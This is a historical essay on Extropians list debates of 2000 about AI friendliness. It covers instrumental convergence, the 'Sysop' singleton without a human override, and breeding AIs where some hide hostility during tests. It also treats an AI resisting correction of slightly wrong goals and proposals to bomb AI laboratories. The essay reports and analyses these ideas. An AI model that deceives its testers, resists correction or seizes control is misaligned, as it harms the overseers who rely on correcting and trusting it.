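In 1999 den Otter told the list that he trusted no Power but himself. The next year he said he expected an AI to turn on people because a mind with goals has to stay alive to pursue them, staying alive requires control over its surroundings, and other minds reduce that control. Yudkowsky replied that selfishness comes from evolution and that a designed mind need not have it. They argued in January 2000 and again in March, in a thread called "Otter vs. Yudkowsky". In September a wider group took up the problem after one member asked why an AI would want to be friendly.

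### Survival as a means

In January den Otter said that, without hard data, people had to assume a 50 per cent chance of AIs causing human extinction. Yudkowsky answered that this was good enough for him. He saw no advantage in being the first Power oneself, because a change that could destroy a person's concern for others was just as likely to destroy their concern for themselves. Den Otter disagreed because he thought altruism had evolved only to help a creature survive among its peers. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else would have no use for altruism, but would still need to be alive to achieve anything. He added that he really put the risk of extinction much higher, but preferred a less controversial figure for discussion.

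Den Otter gave the full argument on 18 March. Superintelligences that want to do something must stay alive to do it, and survival requires control, "the more the better". Another intelligent being is by definition something they do not fully control, so they will study it and rank it by the threat it poses and the benefit it offers. They can relax only around minds that are sure to remain insignificant or that permanently agree with them. Den Otter expected self-preservation to appear in any intelligent system with motives, without anyone programming it, and thought a system without goals would do nothing.

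One of Yudkowsky's two replies was that human moral reasoning favours the reasoner because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. An AI has no such history, so Yudkowsky thought it no more likely to favour itself than to favour den Otter or "some quark somewhere".

Yudkowsky's other reply did not depend on evolution. In the AI design he was working on, the system would pursue supergoals for their own sake and subgoals only as a means to other goals. He accepted that survival might be a "ubiquitous subgoal", but argued that a subgoal cannot justify defeating the goal it serves. If an AI is trying to stay alive in order to protect people, it makes no sense for it to kill them to stay alive. He later compared den Otter's argument to saying that a rational operating system would shut down all its programs because it could not trust them. He conceded that it might be valid logic for an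 AI to destroy humans because they threatened "the goal of manufacturing shoes".

Den Otter agreed that an AI which kept its original goals would presumably cause no trouble, but he feared it would lose them through a glitch or some mental process nobody yet understood. He also suggested that a mind free to redesign itself would eventually choose permanent bliss. Yudkowsky answered on 26 March that the existing system has to approve any such change, and an AI with the goal of protecting people has no reason to replace it with the goal of pleasure. Bostrom used the same reasoning in his 2003 paper. The argument covers changes the AI chooses, but not glitches. Yudkowsky also made an exception, since he still expected an AI to abandon its instructions if it discovered an objective morality.

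### The Sysop

Yudkowsky wanted to put one AI in charge of everyone's safety. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a mind that carries out a set of instructions "for lack of anything better to do". It would offer den Otter the chance to upload himself and become more intelligent, but it would stop him from harming anyone else. To do this, it would have to stay smarter than him, and it would probably let him reach the outside world only through an API, a fixed set of requests that a program can make of the system it runs on. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive, because the Sysop would grant any request that did not conflict with its own goals. The Sysop would have been what Bostrom later called a singleton, a single decision-making power with no rival at the highest level.

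This was a strange proposal to make to a list full of libertarians. Den Otter asked how members would react if a government wanted to implant everyone with a chip that corrected their behaviour when they tried to hurt someone. He did not see why greater intelligence should make the same coercion acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that people distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, and that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. His reply answers the worry about abuse of power, but not the objection in More's Principles, which rejected coercion even for a person's own good.

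Den Otter also asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided that planning one would create social anxiety, which would do more damage than having no override. He said the programmers would have to get it right the first time, by which he meant building a system that could tolerate flaws. He thought that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be millions of years to a mind that fast.

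Another member, sayke, preferred to run away and called dibs on Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky told him that leaving the planet would protect him from China but not from a Power. He urged sayke to think of the Sysop as an "awesomely powerful tool" instead of a competing agent, although users can normally put a tool down and the Sysop had no override. When sayke asked to be the Sysop himself, Yudkowsky refused because he could not see sayke's source code and would almost certainly not trust it if he could.

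Den Otter would accept a Sysop temporarily if it became clear that uploading and escape into space would not work. If somebody had to build one, he wanted three to ten of them, with each command needing a majority vote, like the main computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky thought the idea that a committee is more reliable than an individual came from human politics, where people's blind spots may cancel out. He thought several minds with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble", and would instead put the redundancy inside one mind by giving it several versions of each module.

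If three AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two go wrong is only 2.8 per cent. If the faults all come from one shared design mistake, that chance is 10 per cent. The Shuttle's engineers guarded against this with a fifth computer running separately written software, and den Otter's committee of AIs would have needed something similar. The committee also fits badly with his main argument, according to which each AI should regard the others as threats. He joked that the AIs might start by trying to assassinate each other.

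### Thirty per cent against 0.1 per cent

On 14 March Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter by comparing two probabilities. He wanted a consensus of all major Extropians, because he thought rational people given the same facts should agree. He wrote that a Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working, while uploading without one gave any particular person at most a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving. He asked members to picture two boxes with those odds of survival and to ignore everything else, including what was inside them.

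Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". The 0.1 per cent followed from symmetry, because if a thousand people upload themselves and fight until one is left, each has a one in a thousand chance of surviving.

Three days later Yudkowsky defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent instead of the single figure. He based the upper limit on how little anyone could know and on the absence of visible superintelligences in space. For the lower limit, he argued that people would win if they could give a Sysop stable goals of their choosing, and that nobody knew enough to be more than 90 per cent sure they couldn't. But ignorance does not guarantee a chance of at least 10 per cent. If success needs four independent things to go right and each has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 6 per cent.

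This hardly matters to the comparison, since even 1 per cent is ten times better than 0.1 per cent. The 0.1 per cent figure was easier to attack. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 26 March, den Otter accepted 10 to 70 per cent as "reasonable enough" for the Sysop and claimed similar odds for uploads. He thought the group would be far smaller than a thousand, and that highly rational Powers would make a deal, since even "highly irrational monkeys" had avoided a nuclear war. If ten people fought to the death instead of a thousand, each would have a 10 per cent chance by symmetry alone.

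Yudkowsky granted that a standoff between Powers might be physically stable, and put the chance at 20 to 40 per cent. He still doubted that uploads could keep pace with one another long enough to reach it, and he thought a small group was less likely to obtain the technology. These doubts are reasonable, but they are guesses about engineering and politics, and by this stage the argument depended little on symmetry.

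Yudkowsky also compared the payoffs, which were an equal share of the solar system under the Sysop, or 10^47 particles to compute with, and the whole of it for a successful uploader, or 10^56. He put the chance of success at 10 to 70 per cent for the Sysop and 0.0000001 to 0.1 per cent for uploading. Multiplying each payoff by its chance gives at most 7 × 10^46 particles for the Sysop and at least 10^47 for uploading, so a person who only wanted as much matter as possible should upload. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. Den Otter thought only a superintelligence could know that, but he said his main concern was safety anyway.

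### Den Otter and instrumental convergence

Den Otter's argument resembles what AI researchers now call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones because some things are useful for almost any purpose. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will*. Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off.

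| Den Otter in 2000 | Omohundro in 2008 |
| --- | --- |
| A mind must stay alive to pursue any goal. | The same: systems will tend to protect themselves. |
| Survival requires control over the surroundings. | Close: systems will tend to acquire resources, for any use that serves the goal as well as for safety. |
| Other minds reduce control, so they are potential threats. | Close: other agents may interfere, or hold resources the system could use. |
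| The mind becomes selfish and may drop its first goals. | Different: the system protects its original goals from change. |

The last row matters most. If somebody offers to replace an AI with a better one that has the same goal, an AI that values its survival only as a means should accept, while a selfish one should refuse. Den Otter called survival a "super-subgoal", which is almost exactly the later idea, but he often wrote as though this subgoal would override the AI's main goal. Yudkowsky corrected this mistake and supplied other parts of the later argument. He said that an AI would not willingly change its goals, and that any AI clever enough to be useful would see for itself that it needed to improve.

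But Yudkowsky was too quick to call the survival argument "bankrupt". His reply works if the programmers have given the AI exactly the right goal. If the Sysop had a slightly wrong idea of what protecting people meant, it would expect a correction to make it do less of what it counted as protecting, so it would have a reason to prevent the correction. In his remark about shoes, Yudkowsky conceded this for a machine that was never meant to care about people.

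Yudkowsky later gave this danger much more weight. In a definition of instrumental convergence that Econlib (2016) quotes, he described a paperclip maximiser that wants to improve itself and control resources, and that hides its real thoughts from its programmers until it is nearly certain of winning. On the Extropians list in March 2003, he had mentioned an AI devoted to making endless paperclips, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper with the same example.

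### Zero Powers's question

By September 2000 Yudkowsky was signing his posts as a research fellow of the new Singularity Institute. On the 5th, Zero Powers wrote that it was obvious why people would want a friendly AI, but not why the AI would want to be friendly to them. Zero Powers worried that it would find human problems puny, resent the demands on its time and prefer to explore the universe, but did not expect it to be malignant, like the monster in one of Vinge's novels.

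Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers would feel this way as an evolved human with instincts for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation. Yudkowsky argued that if all supergoals were ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people asked, again "for lack of anything better to do". Zero Powers answered that friendship and returning favours were evolved human habits too, and asked why Yudkowsky expected an AI to have them. Yudkowsky said he didn't. In his view, the programmers had to be friendly to the AI so that they would tell it the truth and help it understand its instructions, which it needed in order to carry them out.

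Zero Powers also thought that a superintelligence would need curiosity, and that a curious mind would not sit around granting wishes. Yudkowsky answered that it would seek knowledge to grant wishes better. As in den Otter's argument about survival, the AI acquires a human-looking drive without having evolved it, because the drive helps with something else.

By 6 September Zero Powers was asking what would keep the AI to its task once it began asking existential questions. Yudkowsky said that it would not drop its instructions merely because they lacked an ultimate justification, but that if there was an objective morality, the instructions would "get junked anyway". Zero Powers reasonably took this as an admission that there was little assurance of a friendly AI.

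Jon Reeves asked the opposite question, why an AI would want to be unfriendly when exterminating billions of people would take so much time and energy. Yudkowsky answered on 7 September that it would have no such motive. The danger, he said, was an AI that saw no particular difference between people and other matter and used them "for spare parts". Friendliness would be among its goals only "because the programming team put it there". This is a better account than the one he had given two days before, because an AI would grant a request only if it already had the goal of granting requests. Without that goal, a machine with nothing better to do might just as easily ignore everyone.

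### Breeding friendly machines

J. R. Molloy proposed instead to breed AIs for friendliness. Researchers would make millions of them and let them compete for the right to reproduce. The friendliest would become the parents of the next generation, and the researchers would terminate the rest. Molloy expected that by the time the AIs passed human intelligence, many generations of culling would have made them more trustworthy than any person. Molloy saw it as an advantage that this could be done with AIs, since nobody could legally or ethically do it to children.

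Eugene Leitl agreed that AI would probably come from evolutionary methods, since he saw no chance of humans programming a superintelligence line by line. The plan alarmed him for that reason, and within weeks he was calling for force against AI laboratories. He asked how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and certify that none would be hostile in any possible situation. He thought the useful ones would be the hardest to contain, because if their behaviour were predictable, a simple algorithm could do their work. He expected that, with enough of them in use for long enough, one would either reveal a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into something dangerous.

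The hidden tendency is a serious problem for Molloy. In an invented population of 1,000 AIs, 900 are friendly, 90 are openly hostile and 10 are hostile but behave well whenever anyone is testing them. Culling removes the 90 but leaves the other 10, whose share rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Further culling by the same test will not remove them.

Leitl also explained that cooperation evolves only when the parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and both gain. People would fail the last condition, he argued, because a superintelligence would gain about as much from them as a villa owner gains from an ant colony three streets away. When Molloy suggested that AIs would love the people who made them happy, Leitl answered that nobody can return a god's favours. Samantha Atkins looked for reasons why such a god should still care about people, such as our being intelligent or having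 created it, then told herself to explain them to the chimps. She could only hope that compassion between species would turn out to be logical. Later that week she wrote that people could make a good outcome more likely but that there were "utterly no guarantees".

Molloy kept repeating the plan, and on 27 September Leitl objected that most of the herd was irrelevant. Only the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement would count, because it would wipe out its competitors, and nothing ensured that this one would stay friendly. Leitl argued that it would then spread through the network, sending out mutated copies of itself faster than anyone could add computers. The copies would soon compete for machines, and the less fit would disappear. Evolution would begin again, no matter how the first AI had come about.

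Yudkowsky asked what goal would make an AI split into competing kinds. Splitting would not help it be friendly, survive, be happy or change the world in any particular way. It would make sense only for an AI with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense.

### Evolved or designed

If AIs come out of an open struggle to survive and copy themselves, den Otter's gloomiest conclusion is plausible. AIs that look after themselves would leave more copies, and in the end they may value their own survival for its own sake, as people do. Yudkowsky's point about evolved instincts does not apply, because these AIs would have evolved too. Molloy's breeders would improve on this by rewarding friendliness instead of survival, but only as far as they could recognise friendliness.

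A designed AI need not have human resentment, boredom or love of power. *The Selfish Machine*, a recent philosophy paper, describes optimists who still argue that AIs will lack a drive for dominance because natural selection did not produce them. But den Otter's claim that a mind must survive to reach its goals doesn't depend on natural selection, so it also holds for a designed AI. How the AI responds to that need depends on the goal its designers gave it.

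Leitl's argument depends on copies differing from one another and passing on their differences. But an AI that cares about its goal has good reason to copy itself exactly, and computers can check a copy for errors. A blog post also titled *The selfish machine* similarly treats computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because the most infectious ones spread but often do not mutate. In a passage that Molloy quoted on 2 October, Leitl argued that even the Sysop would become a population, since a single mind can grow only so large and would have to send out clones to govern distant places. Exact copying might keep the clones loyal, but it would not affect an AI that somebody else had built with other goals. Competition can therefore return even if every AI is designed, as long as there is more than one.

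Today's developers repeatedly adjust a model towards behaviour that scores well. This is closer to Molloy's scheme than to Yudkowsky's. Leitl's warning about hidden tendencies applies to it, because a model that behaves well only when tested can score the same as one that always behaves well.

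## September and October 2000: the proposal to bomb AI laboratories

In late September 2000, while list members were still arguing about whether an AI would want to be friendly, Eugene Leitl wrote that he would destroy AI laboratories with nuclear weapons if they convincingly threatened everyone's survival. Yudkowsky replied on 29 September under the subject line "Eugene's nuclear threat", and members argued about it for ten days.

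Leitl had reached this position in steps. On 18 September, in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (Leitl, 2000), he demanded proof that a self-improving AI would keep to its constraints while its complexity exploded. He also doubted that programmers could build one without evolutionary methods, which he distrusted. On 27 September he wrote that once such an AI was loose in the world's networks, only concerted action could be decisive, and "local pinpricks" would merely annoy it. The next day he asked for "iron-clad reasons" to expect friendly AIs and said he couldn't think of any. At that point he still wanted only that nobody build AIs by evolution until uploading was mature. He didn't believe people could give up the technology for good, but he thought that delaying some inventions and speeding up others might save them.

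If nobody can stop a dangerous AI once it has escaped, somebody has to stop it earlier, including in laboratories that refuse to wait. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) quotes Leitl as saying that he "would literally nuke individual facilities" as standard procedure against "Armageddon class threats". Leitl compared himself to the Peacers, who suppress advanced technology in one of Vinge's novels. This reminded another member of the "artilect war", a forecast by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that den Otter (1999) had copied to the list a year earlier in *Artilects & stuff*. De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build vastly superior machines and to fight a war that would kill billions. Leitl replied that he did not like where the logic was leading either.

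### Dead researchers against everyone dead

In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 October, Leitl defended the proposal by arguing that a mistake on his part would leave "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", whereas a mistake by the researchers would kill everyone on Earth and on any inhabited planets within millions of light years.

Yudkowsky thought that Leitl's mistake could kill everyone too, because a world without superintelligence might fall to grey goo. He left the distant planets out of the comparison, arguing that if one small planet could do that much damage, some alien species would already have done it to us. He also pointed out that Leitl's mistake would involve deliberate murder, and that if Leitl could kill researchers whose work he feared, so could everyone else. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto's headquarters, and Yudkowsky could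 kill Leitl for slowing down AI in favour of nanotechnology. He asked whether a world that handled new technologies this way would do better than a nonviolent one.

Leitl replied two hours later that he would also bomb credible developers of grey goo. He excluded modified crops because even their worst case fell far short of extinction. He wanted second, third and fourth opinions before any strike, but did not want to wait until it was too late to act. He wrote that some errors were unavoidable, and he did not claim to be exempt from his own rule. He had once worked in an animal research facility and had decided that the work was worth the risk of an attack. He also wanted to move people into space as soon as possible, because all six billion lived on one planet. He thought space habitats would protect them from grey goo and engineered diseases, but not from a superintelligence.

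Leitl's threshold deals with the case of Monsanto, but members disagreed about which technologies exceeded it. Yudkowsky most feared nanotechnology, Leitl most feared AI, and den Otter most feared any Power other than himself. Each could have used the rule against the others' projects. Extra opinions would be a safeguard only if they came from people who did not already share the fear.

### Trusting the builders

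In his opening post, Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was sure that he knew better than people who had succeeded in creating an AI. "One group creates one mind; one mind creates the Singularity," he wrote, and he did not think any policy could change this. He accepted that people who have to go on living together need votes and laws, but he saw the first superintelligence as a single engineering decision. He thought it was better to trust the engineers, because force and politics would only reduce the chance of a good outcome. He named Drexler and Mitchell Porter among the people whose benevolence he would trust, and said he would trust the competence of any successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI.

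Within an hour he posted a correction. He was willing to trust researchers' good intentions, but was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about relying on the competence of whoever came first. He saw no alternative, because he thought coercion would make things worse, and he hoped that a list of "free-enterprisers" knew better than to propose it. He said all he could do was write up what he knew and try to be first himself.

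Hanson thought this trust was hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky had been saying about the "Earthweb". The name came from a novel by Marc Stiegler, in which a worldwide network pools people's knowledge and lets them bet on the answers, much as in Hanson's idea futures. List member Alex Future Bokov had suggested that such a network might be enough to prevent a technological disaster, and that it would be easier to achieve than a superintelligence and friendly to human goals by definition.

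Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, agreed that the network could string together thousands of flashes of genius, but said each flash would have to fit inside one human mind. He also worried that if most of the betting money belonged to people who blindly disliked AI, the market would reflect their prejudice until they had lost their money. Those losses would take several rounds of similar questions with checkable answers, which Friendly AI did not offer. Two days later he wrote that he had no confidence in any decision process in which humans were the only intelligent parts.

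Hanson combined these remarks with the praise of benevolent scientists and called the result "the Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. He argued that if people believed scientists knew better, nobody would bet against the scientists, who would then effectively run the Earthweb. Yudkowsky wanted to impose on people a choice they would not make themselves.

Yudkowsky accused him of distorting his words. Yudkowsky expected good intentions from perhaps 80 per cent of AI scientists and 70 per cent of people on the street, so he was not claiming that scientists were much nicer than other people. He would trust a successful engineer to build one AI, and might trust a mature Earthweb with one decision, but he thought that having to trust a thousand teams with a thousand AIs would mean doom. He also denied that building a Friendly AI amounted to running anything.

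The number of teams matters. If each has an 80 per cent chance of meaning well, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand all do is about 1 in 10^97. But a single winning team would still have a one in five chance of not meaning well, and it may be incompetent even if it does. Leitl could have cited the 80 per cent figure to support his own argument. It is also hard to see how building the Sysop, which would enforce rules on everybody, would not be a way of running things.

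Samantha Atkins also challenged this trust, asking why a small group working in private should do better than an open project that outsiders could check. She compared the attitude to "my nerds are smarter than your nerds". Yudkowsky had explained that he gave up on open source partly because half-finished versions of a seed AI might disrupt the economy. But without openness, outsiders could not tell whether a team deserved their trust.

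The builders themselves would at least have more evidence than they had in 2000. Yudkowsky wrote on 2 October that his team would first watch how the AI's goals behaved and whether it twisted their suggestions. It would have to give friendly answers in ambiguous cases and stay Friendly through at least one unaided change to its philosophy or design. If it was by then clearly more altruistic than its programmers, and wiser about what altruism meant, he saw no reason not to go ahead. These are sensible tests, although an AI that was hiding its goals might pass them.

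### Finney's assumptions

Finney counted five assumptions that Leitl had to make to conclude that everyone would die if somebody evolved a self-improving AI. Molloy, who thought running experiments would be better than making assumptions, answered them about an hour later.

One assumption is that the method can produce an AI at all. Finney observed that decades of effort had failed to produce near-human intelligence. Molloy replied that aeroplanes were not good for much in 1910, yet people walked on the Moon sixty years later. AI's progress since 2000 has made the assumption much easier to accept.

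The AI then has to improve itself without hitting a bottleneck. Finney doubted that a person with an IQ of 100 could contribute much to an advanced AI project, so an AI that had only reached human level might not be able to either. Smarter minds would also be more complex. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, each improvement would make the next one harder to find, and progress would fizzle out. Molloy said this made no sense, because a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. As with the shrinking doublings of 1998, the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the ability to find them.

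Finney argued that the superintelligence would also have to want to wipe people out. He thought even an evolved AI might be friendly, or might keep people as useful tools. He mentioned Greg Bear's novel *Moving Mars*, in which hidden superintelligences run the Earth behind an apparently diverse and free society. Leitl's argument did not depend on such a motive, since an indifferent AI could use people up as raw material, as Yudkowsky had warned a few weeks earlier.

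An AI would also have to succeed, and it would begin with physical handicaps. Finney thought history and evolution showed that the cleverer side does not always win. Molloy agreed, remarking that Stephen Hawking was only as menacing as his wheelchair could make him. This comparison leaves out what a clever mind can do by paying or persuading other people.

Finney's last assumption, that all this would be bad, is a moral judgement. The other four are predictions and can be used in a calculation. The percentages in this table are invented.

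| Assumption | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The method produces an AI | 50% | 50% |
| The AI meets no bottleneck | 40% | 20% |
| It wants to wipe people out | 25% | 5% |
| It succeeds | 60% | 3% |

None of the four steps is very unlikely, but the chance of all four happening is only 3 per cent. Finney thought a person would have to be "awfully sure" of themselves to plan such final actions against such an uncertain threat. He warned that people who imagine one future in intense detail forget how many others are possible. But a long list of steps does not guarantee a small result, since someone who gives each of the four a 90 per cent chance ends up with 66 per cent.

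With six billion people alive, even a 3 per cent risk of extinction is equivalent to an average loss of 180 million lives. If bombing a laboratory with 1,000 people in it removed the whole risk, the strike would save more lives on average than it took at any risk above one in six million. Finney's doubts alone therefore don't defeat Leitl's comparison of errors, but the comparison justifies far too much. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, so a person who followed Leitl's reasoning could find grounds to bomb almost any ambitious laboratory.

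Leitl also assumed that a strike would reduce the danger. If other researchers started again in secret and in more of a hurry, and the risk rose from 3 to 4 per cent, the strike would have killed 1,000 people and raised the expected death toll by another 60 million. If it instead delayed AI long enough for uploading to come first, and the risk fell to 2 per cent, it would have saved 60 million lives on average. The dispute over force was largely about which outcome was more likely. Yudkowsky said coercion would make things worse and Leitl hoped delay would help, but neither had much evidence.

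### Would replacement be a bad thing?

Finney did not press his doubt about the last assumption very hard. He distinguished mindless grey goo from an "expanding, curious, exploratory" form of life that took humanity's place. He wrote that people justify destroying less intelligent creatures every time they eat meat, and that from far enough away, replacing humanity with a more conscious and perceptive mind "may not be entirely evil". He added that he was not saying it should happen. Molloy was more casual, saying that the winners would decide what had been moral, as they always do. In his 1993 interview, which Goertzel was quoting that September, Moravec had gone further and said that what really matters in the long run is "what's left over".

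Samantha Atkins answered that humans were already an expanding, curious and exploratory form of life. She wanted humanity to be transformed, but thought ending it was "as bad as it gets". She rejected the comparison with food, since some people had become vegans because they found eating higher animals barbaric. She also asked what system of values would let a person step outside humanity and approve of its destruction.

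Hanson said that almost any system allowed for the possibility of preferring AIs, unless it valued only creatures with human DNA. Samantha Atkins replied that human beings must count centrally in human deliberations. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that people care about their children, distant foreigners and animals, and could come to care about AIs in the same way.

Finney was right that people can value AIs, but caring about another creature does not commit anyone to dying for it. Leitl put this more bluntly: "Our children won't eat us, AIs possibly could." Finney's argument also depends on what sort of mind takes over. He described one that was curious and more conscious than people, but a machine that took the planet apart to make shoes might be no better than grey goo. Leitl had no way of knowing which kind a laboratory would produce.

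Leitl recommended caution until people knew how fast AIs would grow. He thought that AIs would have reason to return people's kindness if they grew slowly, but that people would be "reabsorbable scaffold" if AIs grew fast. On 9 October Hanson replied that it was hard to argue against caution, "so sure, let's be cautious", but he still believed that AIs would grow slowly enough to learn to reciprocate.

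### Fear and its alternatives

Samantha Atkins also objected, but for a reason that did not depend on the odds. She thought Leitl's attitude came almost entirely from fear, and that this made it more poisonous than the thing he feared. When Leitl asked what could be more poisonous than the end of the world, she replied on 5 October that she also wanted to prevent everyone from dying. But she believed that fear, even when justified, leads people to conclusions that do not get them what they want and have nasty consequences of their own.

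Leitl had by then described a more limited plan, the "culling of the most dangerous branches using muscle" until humanity was through its most vulnerable period. Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could say when that period would end. She thought people would remain vulnerable until everybody had a secure backup copy. Leitl also proposed screening for brilliant people with destructive urges and locking them up. She replied that this would not work because healthy people sometimes make extremely dangerous decisions without foreseeing the results.

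She wanted a picture of the future attractive enough to win over researchers and the public. Unless it showed how ordinary people could look after their children, she warned, they would be "marching in the streets with torches". She hoped that open research would let others notice dangerous work early, and that humanity would become the superintelligence itself instead of building a separate one. Leitl fully supported this last idea, since a mind that began as a human could be expected to keep its compassion for at least the first few steps. They wanted much the same future, but Leitl was worried about any one group that did not share it, because a shared vision would not protect anyone from such a group.

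### No Turing Police

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute considered the debate a waste of time. He observed that there were no "Turing Police", the agency that keeps AIs in check in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and that none seemed to be developing. He added that Leitl should worry least about his institute, because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, while de Garis was only waiting for faster hardware. Leitl thought perhaps there should be such a police force. But he said he was no good at politics, did not expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades, and was more interested in molecular circuitry. He wrote that the debate had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold".

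Yudkowsky asked whether those were the same laboratories that Leitl had just proposed to bomb. Leitl admitted that molecular circuits would be useful for superhuman AI, but said that nobody could upload without them. He compared them to genetic engineering, which can cure a child's leukaemia or give her Ebola. Yudkowsky replied that inventors are responsible for both the good and the bad, and that historically the good has almost always outweighed the bad. The historical record is poor evidence about extinction, because any species that can examine its own history must have survived all its inventions so far.

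Other participants agreed more with Leitl's warning than with his remedy. Hanson accepted the need for caution, and Samantha Atkins thought that fear was justified. Andrew Lias wrote that the approaching Singularity "scares the hell out of me". He would probably have lobbied to prevent or delay it if he had seen a workable way, but he saw none and planned to be an early adopter instead. Leitl replied that people could at best delay the Singularity, which he expected before 2050. He reasoned that he could only die once, and that a gentler version might make him immortal. "Dunno, sounds good to me," he concluded, five days after Yudkowsky had opened the thread.

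The warning led to little, partly because members were optimistic and partly because most of them disliked state coercion on principle. They therefore mainly compared private violence with private trust, and said little about inspections, licences or treaties. Leitl's choice of nuclear weapons also made his position easier to attack and drew attention away from his proposal of 28 September, which was only that people should wait.

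### Air strikes in 2023

Yudkowsky himself later proposed using force, in an essay that *Time* published on 29 March 2023. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for governments to shut down all large training runs and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The limit would fall as training methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would sign agreements and track every GPU, the type of chip used for training. They should also "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war.

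Leitl imagined that he, or someone who thought as he did, would judge whether a particular laboratory was a convincing threat. Under the 2023 plan, states would instead enforce a limit that every developer knew in advance, and a developer could avoid an attack by obeying it. This removes much, but not all, of the danger Yudkowsky described in 2000, when he warned of a world in which anyone could kill researchers they distrusted. A reader on the EA Forum objected that the strikes would also hit countries that had never signed the treaty.

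Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about the builders. In 2000 he would trust a successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI. In 2023 he wrote that there was no plan for building superintelligence safely, and that getting it right on the first critical try was an extraordinary thing to ask of anyone. A commenter on LessWrong thought that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk was about 1 per cent, and that everyone would turn against the machines if it was over 50 per cent. Finney had asked Leitl for a similar estimate of the risk. But 1 per cent of humanity is now about 80 million people, so a risk that low does not by itself make the proposals deranged. People would also have to judge whether enforcement would lower the risk, and how many might die in a war over it.

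## How the list was run and how it handled quarrels

Most members disliked state coercion, and in the early 1990s they tried to run the mailing list without a central authority. Subscribers were supposed to choose their own laws, filter out people they found tiresome, and trade shares in one another's reputations. By 1998 little of this remained, and the Extropy Institute decided who could stay on the list.

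### The private list and its software

By 1993 Harry Shapiro was the list's administrator. Shapiro (1993) signed a message about another mailing list with the motto "Private Communication for the Extropian Community since 1991". Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest* (1993), a bundle of messages dated 17 July, opens with his reminder of the rule against forwarding messages without permission. Tim Freeman later guessed that this rule let people speak without worrying that their employers would find out, and More confirmed that this had been one consideration.

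Ray Cromwell, a student who wrote the list's software with Shapiro, remembered a period of 150 to 300 messages a day, most of them from a handful of people. The software let subscribers block messages from a person or thread by sending the command "::exclude" with the name.

The filtering used a lot of processing time on a commercial computer that the Institute paid for. In September 1993 Cromwell described a plan to charge subscribers $5 to $10 a year, give each an account of electronic money, and require digital postage on every message. He called it only an idea, but by the following spring the software was deducting credits for posts and could enforce a daily quota.

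Timothy May, who had left the list in January 1994, looked back on these schemes in *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997), when members of Cypherpunks were considering similar ones. He wrote that the fee apparently drove membership down and that friends who stayed had found the list much less interesting. Subscribers sent 24 messages in one week of 1994, which fits his account. Burch gave a different reason for abandoning the software, saying it needed more maintenance than part-time volunteers could provide. He wrote that the community could quickly lose cohesion if a repair took even a couple of days.

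### Privately produced law

Members called their legal experiment Privately Produced Law, or PPL. Newstrom described it from memory in February 1999. Each subscriber would join a group with its own rules, also called a PPL. Anyone with a complaint would take it to their own group, which would negotiate with the other person's group.

Newstrom, the list's first paying member, then announced that he was forming a PPL. The Institute refused to set it up, although its welcome message told newcomers that anyone could form one. He insisted that the Institute either recognise his group or change the message, and by his own account was "quite a jerk about it". The Institute eventually declared itself the default PPL for everyone and ruled that new groups needed the approval of existing ones. Newstrom could remember only one other group forming. It was possibly May's, whose only member was May himself,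 so he was bound by nobody else's rules.

May traced the idea partly to the economist David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* was on the Extropians' reading list. In Friedman's theory, competing protection agencies settle their disputes because fighting is expensive and customers can leave. On the mailing list, an agency with one member lost nothing by refusing to negotiate. The only serious penalty was removal from the list, which the Institute controlled.

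The system members actually used was closer to an ordinary court. According to Cromwell, quoted in *Extropians Justice* (May, 1994), a subscriber who felt insulted could press charges and present evidence, and the offender usually got a warning. After three warnings, the offender could not post for 24 to 72 hours. Cromwell thought the system had calmed the list, but May thought it had caused dozens of quarrels, because people argued about the charges, countercharges and judgments as well as the original insult. He concluded that a formal code encourages "law hacking" by people with a grudge.

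Cromwell also reported that the administrator expelled James Donald for forging the headers of a message so that it appeared to come from Perry Metzger. The offence was partly financial, since a forged post used up credits in Metzger's account. Cromwell named the administrator as Harry Hawk. Hawk was almost certainly Shapiro, who had signed a message "hawk" the previous July.

### The Hawthorne Exchange

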